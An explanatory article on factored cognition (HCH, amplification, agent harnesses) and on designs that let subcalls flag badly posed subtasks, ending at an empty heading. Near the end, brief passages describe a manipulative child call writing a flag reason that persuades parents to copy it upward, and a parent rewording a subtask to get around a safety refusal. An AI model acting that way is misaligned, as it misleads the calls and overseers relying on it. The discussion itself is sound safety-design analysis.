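# Letting subcalls flag, question or reformulate a subtask in factored cognition

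## Calls, subcalls and limited context

Factored cognition is a way of answering hard questions by dividing the thinking among many people, or many runs of a language model, each doing one short piece. *Factored Cognition*, the introduction to a research project at the non-profit Ought, describes the pieces as "small and mostly context-free contributions" from agents who do not know the big picture. A call is a single short period of work by one person or model. The first call receives the whole problem, known as the root question, splits it into subtasks, and hands each to another call, which may split its subtask again. The call that hands out a subtask is the parent call, and the call that receives it is the child call, or subcall. Depth is the number of levels of calls between the root question and the lowest call.

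The scheme depends on parents writing answerable subtasks, and they will sometimes fail. A subtask may be ambiguous or rest on a false assumption, and the child that receives it usually has to answer anyway. In the basic scheme, only answers travel back up the tree, but some designs let the child instead flag a problem, ask the parent a question, or propose a better subtask.

A town council might ask whether it can run 40 electric buses from its depot. Nobody at the council knows offhand, but the question can be split easily into smaller ones. How much power would 40 buses draw while they charge overnight, and how much can the depot supply? Two people who had never heard of the council's plan could each look up one figure, and a third could compare them.

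### Humans consulting HCH

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described the purest form of the idea in *Humans Consulting HCH*, which he posted in January 2016 and reposted in 2018 under his forum name (paulfchristiano, 2018). Christiano asks the reader to imagine a man called Hugh, who owns a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to help him. Hugh therefore consults a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. The name is a recursive acronym in which the final H stands for HCH itself. Christiano offered HCH as the best precise definition he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", and conceded that it had plenty of problems.

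One question is how the recursion stops. Vaniver pointed out in a comment on *Humans Consulting HCH* that if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, he builds an infinite tower of calls that does no work. If he answers the questions he can and splits only those that are too complicated, answers return to the calls above and the process ends. *LCM* (2026), a system for managing language-model agents' context, guards against the same infinite recursion by requiring any sub-agent that delegates further to state which part of the work it is handing off and which it is keeping.

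Vaniver also suggested, in passing, that a copy of Hugh could send back the message "I didn't know how to make progress on the subproblem you gave me." This is an objection in the sense used here, because it is a return that doesn't answer the subtask as worded. The definition of HCH allows it, since Hugh may write whatever he likes, but includes no instructions for how the Hugh one level up should handle it.

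Another commenter asked what a finite version with ten levels could achieve if each person had one day and could send ten queries to the next level. Christiano guessed that such a tree might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if people could also pass around references to large bodies of data. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. If every query is used, the tree contains 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ calls, or about 1.1 billion days of work. That is too much to staff with people, so the idea came with a plan for training machines.

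### Amplification and distillation

Amplification combines many weaker answerers into a stronger one. Ought gives the example of a person who has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy is equally capable and has its own 15 minutes, but runs so fast that the person gets its answer immediately. This single step of amplification lets the person use about 25 hours of thinking in 15 minutes. If each copy can also delegate to 100 copies, the total rises to about 2,500 hours.

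Each further level multiplies the computation by roughly 100. Developers counter this with distillation, training a model to imitate what the whole team produces so that one fast call can replace the team. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Amp(M) is the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M, and developers repeatedly train M to imitate Amp(M). As M improves, the human who consults it gives better answers, so M has a better target to imitate. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, a guide to Christiano's programme that he endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, compares amplification to two steps forward and distillation to one step back.

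Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, built a working version. An expert H receives a question Q and writes a subquestion Q₁, which the current model X answers with A₁. After k such exchanges H writes the final answer A. The system stores the transcript

(Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A)

and a second model, H′, learns from these transcripts to predict H's subquestions and final answers. H′ and X then work through fresh questions together, and X trains on the resulting pairs of Q and A. At the start X answers at random, so H gets useless subanswers and can resolve only what needs no help. X learns those easy answers, H can then build slightly harder ones out of them, and X follows.

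The test covered five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. X learned them almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. But the expert was a hand-written program whose subquestions had definite answers by construction, so the experiment did not test what happens when a parent asks a bad question. Christiano and colleagues also noted that the results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. The transcript has places only for questions and answers, so a child could object to a question only by writing the objection where the answer goes.

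### The worker, the workspace and the budget

HCH has no limits on its size, and a real system needs them. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* supplies the bookkeeping. H is now a human worker with 15 minutes for a short task. The algorithm f(x, n) takes a task x and a number n, and must produce a solution while making at most n calls to H. In the simplest case it passes the task to one worker and returns the result:

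f(x, n) = H(x)

This solves only what a person can solve in a quarter of an hour. A relay does better. With three calls,

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The innermost worker goes first, sees the task and the fact that two calls remain, and leaves a partial answer for the next. Recursion goes further still and lets each worker call other workers, up to the overall limit:

f(x, n) = H(x, H_limit n)

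As the limit goes to infinity this becomes HCH.

Every worker sees a workspace, which is a written record with a question at the top, a body for subquestions and their answers, and a space for the reply. Ought uses the example "What is 351 × 5019?" The first worker might ask for 300 × 5019 and for 51 × 5019. Each subquestion goes to another worker in a new workspace with the same layout. The answers, 1,505,700 and 255,969, appear in the body of the first worker's workspace. She adds them and replies 1,761,669, which ends her part in the task.

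The budget limits how large the tree can grow. A parent sets the most that a child may use, the child's reply comes back with the amount it used, and the system deducts only that amount from the parent's budget. If a parent with 20 calls allows a child 6 and the child uses 4, the parent has 16 left. The two unused calls remain available for other subtasks or for repairing this one.

If the clock runs while a worker waits for answers, her 15 minutes limit the whole tree of subcalls beneath her, but stopping it gives her extra time to think. Ought prefers to stop the clock and let a different worker pick up the workspace when the answer arrives. The subcall's reply may then be read by someone who didn't write the question and doesn't know what its author had in mind but left out.

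### What a child call cannot see

Limited context means that each call sees only its own subtask and whatever its parent passes on. Ought imposed this restriction because it wanted data on deliberation that a machine could learn from, and the only concrete way it knew to get that data was to record people taking explicit actions in narrow contexts. If workers could draw on shared background that nobody had written down, the record would be missing part of the reasoning.

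A drawback of limited context is that a child does not know why its parent asked. Ought instructs workers to "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you", which is sensible for a worker who knows what that agent is trying to do. A child that has only the question must infer the purpose from the wording. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes how this can go wrong even with capable and well-meaning agents. In its example, an operator wants to raise YouTube's revenue, and one group of agents proposes more views as a subgoal. Another group pursues views competently without understanding what they are for, for instance by counting each view three times. The subtask looked perfectly answerable, and the second group could not see that its defect lay in how it related to the root question.

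A child that suspects a fault can send only one reply through its return channel. The reply is ordinary text, so a human worker could type "this question makes no sense". But sending it closes the workspace, the parent is expecting a figure, and nothing in the basic design marks the message as anything other than an answer. The same taxonomy later describes follow-up messages between calls, which would partly solve these problems. Its simpler mechanisms treat even the root question as fully specified and provide no way to ask the outside world for more information.

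Agent systems built in 2026 work under much the same rule. *HERMES* (Li, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness, the program that manages a language model's calls, and tests it mainly on competition mathematics. A root agent can launch up to three subagents at a time, all running on the same model, each with room for about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) of text. The root agent's instructions state that a subagent sees only the text of its task, not the original problem, the root agent's conversation or the other subagents. The root agent may copy the whole problem into the task, and some of the strategies it can choose from consist of doing this. When it splits the problem instead, each subagent works on a fragment and may have no way to find out what that fragment is for.

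Li and colleagues gave subagents a limited way to object. They instructed a subagent that lacks essential information to state what is missing instead of guessing, but their report form has fields for the scope, the finding and a boxed answer, with no separate field for an objection. Their results also suggest that delegation under these conditions is difficult in itself. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 37.1% on 238 competition problems when it worked alone in one window and 16.2% when it had to delegate. Training raised the score with delegation to 47.3%. The scores do not separate failures caused by badly worded tasks from other delegation failures. The training optimised only the root agent's part of the exchange, so it did not directly reward subagents for reporting defects in their tasks.

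Other recent systems also limit what parent agents and their sub-agents can see of each other's work. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), where agents translate mathematics into proofs that a computer can check, a sub-agent works from the instructions, notes and files attached to its task and cannot read the conversation of the agent that launched it. *LCM* passes only a sub-agent's final answer to the parent, which saves space in the parent's limited context. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains a model to delegate to new instances of itself, and the parent can store a child's output in a variable of a short program. If the next line of that program adds the output to another number, it cannot use a reply that objects to the subtask in words.

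### Two questions about a bus depot

Suppose each electric bus draws an average of 50 kW through the night, the depot's electrical connection supplies 1,200 kW, and its yard has parking spaces for 60 buses. The connection can then charge 24 buses, but 40 would need 2,000 kW. The correct answer is that the council cannot run 40 electric buses from the depot as it stands.

The root call has the 2,000 kW figure and needs the supply figure. It asks one child, "What is the depot's capacity?" It also has a vague, false belief that somebody upgraded the chargers a few years ago, so it asks another child how much power the 2019 charger upgrade added.

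The child with the capacity question has the depot's site file and nothing about electric buses. A depot's capacity usually means its parking, so the child replies "60 buses", which is true. The parent takes this as the number of buses the depot can charge. Because 60 is more than 40, the council is told yes. A careful parent might have noticed the misunderstanding if the child had replied "60 parking spaces", but the design does not require the child to say which meaning it chose, and the child had no reason to think the choice mattered.

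Suppose instead that this child happens to pick the electrical meaning and replies "1,200 kW". The other child searches the same file for a 2019 upgrade and finds only an old quotation for 800 kW of extra supply. It cannot tell from its workspace whether the upgrade never happened or the record was never filed. It has to return a number, so it returns 800 kW, the only candidate. The parent adds this to 1,200 and gets exactly the 2,000 kW it needs. The council is again told yes and buys 40 buses, although it can charge only 24.

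The child could also have replied "0 kW". The sum would then be correct, and the answer to the council would be no. But the parent's workspace would still record a 2019 upgrade that apparently added no power, perhaps because it replaced old chargers with new ones of the same rating. A later call that estimates the cost of the conversion could assume those new chargers were already installed and leave out their cost.

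## Ways a subtask can be badly posed

Both misleading figures in the bus-depot example are correct answers to questions the parent did not mean to ask. The yard does hold 60 buses, and the old quotation did offer 800 kW. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) proposes thinking of a language model that answers when it should abstain as having misread the question and answered the misreading. The parent receives only the answer, so it has no sign that anything went wrong.

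A subtask is ill-posed when no correct answer would satisfy it as worded. A well-posed subtask must meet three conditions. Its wording, together with whatever the parent passed on, must settle which question the parent is asking. That question must have a true answer, and the system must be able to give some call the facts needed to find it. If any condition fails, more effort by the child will not help, and someone has to change the subtask or supply what it lacks.

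### Four kinds of defect

The question of how much power the 2019 charger upgrade added has a false presupposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* gives Belnap and Steel's definition, which says that a question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when the statement is true. For example, "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" presupposes that a meeting took place. If none did, the right reply is "The meeting did not take place", which logicians call a corrective answer. Most logicians do not count this as a direct answer, meaning one that completely answers the question. "0 kW" was a poor reply about the upgrade because it is a direct answer and does not correct the false presupposition.

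A flag with a reason fixes this defect. The child can't be sure that the upgrade never happened, but it can report that the site file contains no record of one, only an old quotation for 800 kW. The parent can then leave the upgrade out of its sum or have someone check the chargers. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar standard to judge whether a model has abstained properly. A model asked "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" passes if it replies that leopards don't have wings.

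The question "What is the depot's capacity?" is ambiguous because "capacity" could mean parking spaces or electrical supply. The child would naturally ask which one the parent means, but if it can find both figures, it could instead return both with labels. The same judging rules accept either response. Returning every answer only works when the possible readings are few, though. *Who won the last elections?* (Huang, 2025) separates words with several possible references, such as "the Giants" (a football team or a baseball team), from words that depend on a standard, such as "best". A question that depends on a standard can have any number of readings. If the parent asked whether the depot could charge the buses "quickly", the child couldn't list every possible deadline and would have to ask which one mattered.

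A subtask can also lack an input. Suppose the parent tells a child that the depot's connection supplies 1,200 kW and asks how many electric buses it can charge overnight. If each bus draws an average of p kW, the number is

N = 1,200 / p

The child has no figure for p, so it has one equation and two unknowns. The answer is 24 at 50 kW per bus, but at 30 kW it would be 40 and the council could go ahead. *QuestBench* (2025) treats a missing input as a variable that the answer depends on but whose value nobody has supplied, within a constraint satisfaction problem (a set of variables and the rules that link them). Its test problems need at most one such value, so there is a definite smallest question to ask. Here that question is "What average power does each bus draw?", so the repair is again a counter-question.

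*AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of tests of whether models abstain, distinguishes underspecified intent, where it is unclear what the asker wanted, from underspecified context, where the background lacks a key detail. If a child asks what "capacity" means, the parent can answer, unless a different worker has taken over its workspace. If the child asks how much power a bus draws, the parent may not have the figure and may need another child call to find it. A subtask can also omit the question. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) tests models on mathematics problems that researchers deliberately spoiled, in some cases by deleting the question. A parent creates the same defect when it passes on its notes without stating what it wants.

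Finally, a subtask may be clear and free of false assumptions but impossible to carry out with the available sources. To find the depot's supply, the parent might ask for the rating of every transformer and cable between the street and the chargers, so that it can take the smallest. This request is ill-posed only in a slightly looser sense, because a correct answer exists but no file that the system can open contains the ratings. The site file does contain the 1,200 kW limit of the whole connection, so the child can propose a reformulation, "How much power can the depot's connection supply?", and perhaps answer it as well. A flag alone would be accurate, but the parent has not seen the file and would have to guess that this easier route exists.

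### Failures that look similar

A child may also fail to answer a well-posed subtask. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, surveyed research on abstention and grouped its causes under the query, the model and human values. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, wrote matched pairs of prompts to isolate each cause. "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, and adding "2006" fixes it. A question about who wrote "Starlight Reverie", an invented novel, is an example of a gap in the model's knowledge. A request for a tutorial on picking a front door lock is an example of a conflict with human values.

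The same distinctions apply to child calls. A hard subtask has a definite question and a reachable answer that the child fails to find. "I do not know" is then an accurate report about the child, and a second attempt at the same wording may succeed. A child may also lack the tools or budget for a subtask. A child with 15 minutes and a pencil could not simulate a year of charging at the depot, but one with suitable software and 50 calls might. Unlike the request for cable ratings, this subtask needs only a better-equipped child. A child that declines for safety reasons may know the answer. If the parent were reviewing the depot's security and asked how an intruder could cut off its power, the child might refuse even though the question was clear.

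A subtask is not ill-posed if some other call in the system could answer it correctly from the same wording. The parent should distinguish ill-posed subtasks from other failures because the wrong remedy wastes budget. Sending a hard subtask to a stronger child is sensible, but a stronger child given the question about the 2019 upgrade will search the same file and may return the same 800 kW. Rewording fixes an ambiguous question but doesn't help a child that has run out of calls. A parent that keeps rewording after a safety refusal is in effect trying to get around it.

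The child cannot always tell which of these problems it faces. Itai and colleagues class the question about "Starlight Reverie" as a gap in knowledge, but it could just as easily count as a false assumption, since there is no such novel. A model that has never come across a title can't tell whether the book is obscure or imaginary. The child asked about the 2019 upgrade is in the same position. In such cases the child is most useful when it reports what it looked for and did not find, and leaves the diagnosis to the parent.

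Research on models' internal activations gives some support for treating the causes separately. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, compared answerable mathematics and code problems with impossible ones, such as computing cot(−540°), which is undefined. In 11 models they found a direction in the activations that separated the two groups before the model had written anything. Scores along this direction correctly ranked a random impossible problem against a random answerable one about 94% of the time. The direction had little overlap with the one for refusing harmful requests, with an average cosine similarity of 0.087, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no overlap.

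Itai and colleagues found more overlap in Qwen3-4B, where pushing the activations along the direction for one cause of abstention also changed how often the model abstained for the others. The two results are compatible, because Du and Hu studied impossible problems rather than ambiguous ones and first removed the variation that answerable problems share. When they left that variation in, the average cosine rose to 0.240. A model's readiness to refuse harmful requests is therefore weak evidence that it will object to a badly posed subtask.

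### Poorly posed questions on Reddit

Ambiguity is hard to define because people leave things unsaid all the time without causing trouble. In *No Questions are Stupid, but some are Poorly Posed*, Srikanth, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) base their definition on inquisitive semantics, a theory that identifies the meaning of a question with the information that would resolve it. An information state is the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, that are compatible with what somebody knows, so learning more makes the set smaller. A state supports a question if its information resolves the question, and the question's meaning is the set of all states that support it. If a state resolves a question, the question must stay resolved when more information is added (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

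Suppose the depot's connection supplies either 1,200 or 2,000 kW and its yard holds either 40 or 60 buses. That gives four worlds:

(1,200, 40), (1,200, 60), (2,000, 40), (2,000, 60)

The reply "60 buses" leaves the state {(1,200, 60), (2,000, 60)}. This resolves the question of parking, because both remaining worlds have 60 spaces, but not the question of supply, which is 1,200 in one world and 2,000 in the other. We can't say whether the state resolves "What is the depot's capacity?", because the wording doesn't determine which of the two figures has to be the same in both worlds. Even a child that knew both figures would have this problem.

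Srikanth and colleagues call a question poorly posed if an answerer who reasons about what the asker wants still can't identify a dominant interpretation. A question can therefore require inference and still be well posed. Whether it is well posed also depends on the setting. "How do you do happy hour?" is baffling on a general forum, but on a forum about alcoholism it is probably about staying sober, and on one for international students it is probably about etiquette. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) makes a related point about the questions researchers use to test models. In conversation, shared context would settle what these questions mean, but the test omits that context, and the words alone don't determine the intended answer. A parent creates the same problem when it sends a child the words of a question without the context.

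Srikanth and colleagues selected 500 exchanges from the Reddit forum r/NoStupidQuestions, each with a question, an answer and the asker's reply. A language model had judged the asker unsatisfied in 400 of them and satisfied in the other 100. Four linguists inferred from the question and answer alone how the answerer had interpreted the question. Three others used the reply to rewrite the question as the asker had meant it. In one exchange, the asker wanted to know why TI-84 calculators are still "so huge". The answerer took this to mean popular and explained why teachers like them, but the asker had meant bulky.

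To score each question, the researchers had two language models list its possible interpretations, an average of 9.3 per question without duplicates. Another model matched every comment in the thread to the interpretations it addressed. The researchers weighted comments by upvotes and converted the totals into shares. If interpretation i has share pᵢ, the score is the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

which is low when answerers settle on one interpretation and high when they spread evenly over many. As a check, two people rated how likely each interpretation was without seeing the thread. Their ratings were also more spread out for the 50 highest-scoring questions than for the 50 lowest. The score does not detect false assumptions, however. Everyone would read the question about the 2019 upgrade in the same way, so it would score low.

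Twelve models then answered the same questions in at most five sentences each. Neither people nor models settled on a single interpretation of the poorly posed questions, but an average human answer addressed 44% of the listed interpretations and an average model answer 77%. Srikanth and colleagues describe people as picking specific interpretations and negotiating with the asker, while models try to cover everything. Even when people agreed on an interpretation, models tended to choose another or spread their answers across several. For example, most people took "Why can't I get drunk?" to be about a way of drinking that doesn't lead to intoxication, while models brought up the legal drinking age and medications.

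Part of this gap may come from the set-up. Models wrote the lists of interpretations, which could make it easier for models' answers to match them. People on Reddit could also read any text beneath a post's title, while the models received only the title, much like a child call with limited context. A child that gives several interpretations, as the models did, lets its parent choose among them, which is better than silently picking the wrong one.

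### Steps that no source can answer

Askers on Reddit were sometimes unsure what they wanted to know, but a parent can also begin with a clear question and produce an ill-posed subtask by splitting it badly. Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, ran into this problem when they built StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes-or-no questions that crowdworkers had broken down into steps. A sensible way to split the title question is to ask when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented, then compare the dates. But a worker could also write "What items did Aristotle use?" followed by "Is a laptop among them?" The logic is sound, but no source lists everything Aristotle used.

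Geva and colleagues call a question feasible if their source, Wikipedia, contains enough evidence to answer every step. They observed that infeasible steps often came from workers who kept too close to the wording of the original question. So they required workers to name, for each step, a Wikipedia page where they expected to find the answer, though workers didn't have to open it. Trying to think of a page that lists everything Aristotle used is hard, which encourages the worker to look for another way to answer the question before passing the step on. A parent at the bus depot could apply the same rule to the cable ratings by naming the file where it expected a child to find them.

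Three other workers then searched Wikipedia for evidence for each decomposition. They could flag a step by ticking a box if they found only some of the evidence or none. For 88.3% of the questions, the workers between them found evidence for every step. A failed search doesn't prove that a step is infeasible, though. When experts reviewed one worker's evidence for each of 100 questions, they judged it insufficient for 21. They expected that Wikipedia held the evidence for 12 of these and thought it was probably absent for the other 9.

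Geva and colleagues report that naming a page leads to feasible steps, but they give no figures for decompositions written without the rule, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Their workers also saw the correct answer and the facts that the question's author had in mind. A parent call that is still looking for the answer has neither, and may well write more infeasible steps.

### Well-worded subtasks that miss the point

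A child can, at least sometimes, discover each of these defects by reading the subtask carefully or searching for the answer. But a subtask can be free of them and still serve the root question badly. Suppose the parent had instead asked "How many buses can park at the depot?" The question has one meaning, and the site file contains the true answer. If the parent then treats that answer as the number of buses the depot can charge, the council gets the same wrong advice as before.

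The child has no grounds to object here because, as in the YouTube example, the mistake is in how the subtask relates to the parent's purpose, and the child cannot check that from the wording alone.

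## Returning a flag instead of an answer

A child that does notice a fault in its subtask needs a way to report it that the parent cannot mistake for an answer. The simplest design changes only the return type, which is the kind of value a call may send back. If Q is the set of possible subtasks and A the set of possible answers, a call in the basic scheme works as a function

f: Q → A

The new design adds one more value, ⊥:

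f: Q → A ∪ {⊥}

Here a child returns the flag ⊥ to signal to its parent that it could not properly answer the subtask as posed. The child may attach a reason.

The flag must not look like any answer in A. "0 kW" failed as a warning about the 2019 upgrade because it is also a possible answer. Each return therefore needs a label, "answer" or "flag", that the harness checks before it uses the contents. This helps most when a parent has written a short program to combine its children's results. Without the label, the program may take the figure 800 from a flag's text and add it to 1,200, when it should stop and return the problem to the parent.

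### What a parent can do with a flag

Suppose the parent asks the child about the 2019 charger upgrade, and the child returns a flag, explaining that the site file has no record of an upgrade, only a quotation for 800 kW. The parent could reword the subtask as "How much power can the depot's connection supply today?", which doesn't assume that an upgrade took place. It could also send the original question to a call that can search the electricity company's records, because the flag covers only the site file.

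If another child has already reported that the whole connection supplies 1,200 kW, the parent can drop the question about the upgrade because it has enough information to tell the council no. Dropping a subtask is riskier when the parent can't get the missing figure another way. The answer can look just as complete without that figure, so the parent should say in its reply that the figure is missing.

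A parent should flag its own task when that task is the source of the fault its child has flagged. Suppose the root call asks an intermediate call what the chargers have been worth since the 2019 upgrade, and the intermediate call asks a child what the upgrade cost. The child's flag shows the intermediate call that the question it was given rests on the same false assumption. Asking its children other questions won't fix that, so it should flag its own task, which returns the problem to the call that made the assumption. If the fault is in the root question, the flag goes to the council, and someone can go to the depot and check the chargers.

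Passing every flag upward would make a large tree fragile, though. Suppose a root question depends on 100 calls at the lowest level, each with an independent 2% chance of returning a flag, and every parent responds to a flag by flagging its own task. The chance that the root question ends in a flag is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If the parents just above those calls can repair nine flags in ten, the chance falls to about 18%. A parent should therefore usually try a repair first, if the child flagged early enough to leave budget for one.

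A parent can also ignore the flag. If it needs a number, it may guess one, and here it could easily use the 800 kW mentioned in the child's reason. The council then gets the same yes as before. Or the parent may resend the subtask in the same words and get the same flag until its budget runs out. The return type prevents neither mistake. A harness could hold back the parent's reply until the parent has recorded what it did about each flag. This would not guarantee a sensible response, but it would leave a record for a later check.

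### Early proposals for human workers

In a comment on paulfchristiano's post about HCH, Vaniver suggested that a copy of Hugh could report making no progress, and used a mathematical proof as the example. Hugh thinks he could prove a conjecture if he had three lemmas, A, B and C, so he gives each to a copy of himself. The copy working on A decides that it needs Aa, Ab and Ac, and passes those to further copies. It gets back a mixture of proofs, disproofs and "indeterminates". It can then write its conclusion about A or start new copies on other parts of the problem, so one indeterminate lemma doesn't necessarily make the whole proof fail. But the copy cannot tell from the word "indeterminate" whether the lemma was too hard or badly stated.

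Vaniver also wanted to catch circular chains of questions, which no call can detect from its own question alone. Suppose one call has to work out how many buses the depot can charge, and asks how much power each bus will get. Its child plans to divide the supply by the number of buses, so it asks how many buses the depot can charge. Each question is reasonable by itself, but answering the first now depends on already having its answer. Vaniver proposed that Hugh pass down the "stack trace", a record of all the questions above the current one. The lowest call could then find that its question already appears two levels up and flag it as circular.

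The record grows with depth and gives each call much more to read than its own subtask, which weakens the rule of limited context. A program could compare the questions instead, but it would easily miss a reworded repeat. Richard Kennaway, replying to Vaniver, proposed that Hugh ask the machine only questions "smaller" than his own in some well-ordered sense. This would rule out circles without any flags, but someone would have to define "smaller" for questions in ordinary English.

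Ought allowed for missing answers differently, with persistent workspaces that start with a "null answer" and stay open after a reply. It described them because a wrong reply from the middle of the tree can spoil the overall answer if the workers who use it are careless. One after another, workers make a small improvement to the reply, or pass if they see nothing to improve. When a worker changes a reply, the system marks the parent's workspace as stale, meaning that somebody should look at it again. It does the same to the child's workspace when a worker edits the wording of a subquestion.

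This arrangement would suit flags well. A child could replace its flag with an answer after somebody found a missing file, and a worker would then look at the parent again. A parent could change "capacity" to "electrical supply" and the child's workspace would still contain its notes on the site file. But a null answer alone is a poor flag. A workspace contains one before anybody has started and still contains one after five workers have read the question and left it unanswered, and whoever works on the parent would need to know which had happened. Ought did not settle how the system should choose the next workspace to edit, but suggested that looping over all of them might be good enough in theory. In practice, such a loop would keep sending workers back to questions that nobody can answer.

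### Refuse, not-understood and failure

Designers of software agents had to deal with unanswerable requests long before language models could delegate. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, wrote standards for messages between programs. Its library of message types (FIPA, 2002) includes several replies a program can send when it does not do what another program asked.

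A program sends "failure" when it attempted an action it had considered feasible but did not complete it, such as opening a file that did not exist. It sends "not-understood" when it could not interpret a message, perhaps because the message used an unfamiliar vocabulary. This is the only message type in the library that every compliant program must implement. A program sends "refuse" when another program asks whether a statement is true and it does not have the answer or will not share it. *ACL & Protocols*, which briefly defines these messages, includes giving a reason in its definition of a refusal.

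The standard for requests, also from FIPA (2002), specifies when a program can send each reply. It can refuse a request only before agreeing to it, and report failure only after agreeing. It can send "not-understood" at any point, which may end the exchange and cancel any commitments made during it. A child call could use the distinction between refusal and failure to show whether it objected on first reading or only after a search.

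The question about the 2019 upgrade doesn't fit this scheme well. The child understands the question, so "not-understood" would be wrong. "Failure" would imply that finding the figure is feasible, or was when the child tried. "Refuse" comes closest, because FIPA lets a program refuse when it cannot establish what a description refers to, and "the power added by the 2019 upgrade" refers to nothing. But a program that knows the answer and withholds it sends the same message, so the parent has to rely on the reason to tell the two cases apart. FIPA does not guarantee that the receiver of a "not-understood" message will understand the reason in it. It asks only that a cooperative program try to explain the misunderstanding constructively. The reason for a "failure" may even be the constant "true", which carries no information.

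### Unresolved results in HTN-Orchestrate

*HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for language-model agents that attaches a similar mark to finished subtasks. A planner splits a task into a tree of subtasks, and each orchestrator takes one subtask from the bottom of the tree and sends workers to research and check it. The orchestrator returns a summary, references to the evidence and an outcome, either "resolved" or "exhausted_unresolved". The second means that a decisive piece of evidence is still missing after the workers have tried the available routes. Another field records why execution failed, if it did.

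Subtasks that depend on an unresolved result still run, using whatever partial evidence it contains. The planner uses the unresolved mark later, when it combines results and decides whether the current tree can still produce an answer. If it can't, the system extracts the supported facts, each with a verbatim quotation and a source, and adds what remains unresolved and why the previous attempt stopped. The planner then uses this information to write a new tree. One test question was about the third song in a list on a music blog, and the first search failed to find the right post. The planner kept the candidate albums and the rejected posts and wrote a new tree, and a search in that tree found the post. A version of the system that could not rebuild the tree gave the wrong song.

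Deng and colleagues tested the system on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a collection of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. They allowed one rebuild per question. The system rebuilt its tree on 35 questions and answered 27 of those correctly, though it might have got some of them right without rebuilding. Over all 200 questions, it answered 92.0% correctly with rebuilding and 89.5% without, and the average number of workers per question was 23 with rebuilding and 19 without.

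The full system answered five more questions correctly than the version without rebuilding. It was right on nine questions that the other version got wrong, and wrong on four that the other version got right. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 27% of the time. Deng and colleagues also ran each version only once per question. This is weak evidence that rebuilding helps, and weaker evidence about flags for ill-posed subtasks. "Exhausted_unresolved" describes the state of the evidence, so a planner could receive the same mark for a hard question and for a question about something that never happened.

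### Flags for dangerous topics

A designer may also want calls to flag certain topics even when they could answer. A worker deep in a large tree might come across an argument or threat that turns them against the purpose of the whole system, such as an apparently valid proof that somebody will torture copies of them unless they return a particular answer. A rulebook could therefore instruct workers to return a fixed message that they cannot answer safely whenever a question concerns politics or decision theory (the study of rational choice, including how to respond to threats). A model trained on these workers would, with luck, learn to do the same, but it might still depart from the rulebook if it encountered a stronger reason to do so than any in its training examples.

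The resulting system is deliberately less capable, because it flags many questions it would otherwise have tried to answer. This is a serious loss if such systems are also speeding up science and technology. People would get far more help with inventing things than with deciding how to use them, since moral and social questions are hard to separate from politics. People also can't always avoid decision theory. If a rival threatens them, they have to respond, and a system that flags the topic leaves them to do so without its help.

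One reply is that the restricted system only has to help researchers build a safer successor, which could handle politics later. This reply is more convincing for politics than for decision theory, because researchers may need a lot of decision theory to build the successor.

The parent also needs to be able to tell these flags from the others. A question about how to respond to a threat may be well posed, but a parent that receives an unexplained flag may assume the wording is at fault and keep changing it until some child answers.

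### How much of a reason to give

The child could return a bare flag, choose a reason from a fixed list, or explain the problem in its own words. Suppose the list has five entries: ambiguous, false assumption, missing input, no source and forbidden topic. If subtasks have at most 20 words, the child could also give the position of the word that caused the problem. Assuming a vocabulary of 10,000 words for free text, the possible flags for "What is the depot's capacity?" compare as follows.

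| Kind of flag | Example | Number of possible flags |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | "Flag" | 1 |
| Reason from the list | "Ambiguous" | 5 |
| Reason and word number | "Ambiguous, word 5" | up to 100 |
| 20 words of free text | An explanation that "capacity" could mean 60 parking spaces or 1,200 kW of supply | 10⁸⁰ |

If a child returns a flag without a reason, the parent has to guess whether to reword the question, find another child or give up. If the child also picks a reason from the list, the parent usually knows which to do, and a simple program could send each flag to the right procedure. But the child then has to diagnose the problem. The child asked about the 2019 upgrade would have to guess between "false assumption" and "no source". Adding "searched and found no record" to the list would let it report what it knows.

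Free text helps the parent most. The explanation in the table contains both figures, so the parent can pick out 1,200 kW without making another call. But free text lets the child add claims the parent never asked about to the parent's workspace. A faulty child might flag the upgrade question and say that the work took place in 2021 and added 800 kW. The parent, which had already assumed an upgrade, would probably accept the correction and again reach 2,000 kW.

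A manipulative child could write a reason for its flag that persuades each parent to flag its own task and copy the reason upward. This resembles the "universal answer" imagined by the commenter cousin_it, also responding to paulfchristiano's post, which brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Christiano replied that HCH has more than one solution if chains of questions can go on forever, and that if one of the solutions is bad, somebody has to rule it out.

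### Limiting what passes between calls

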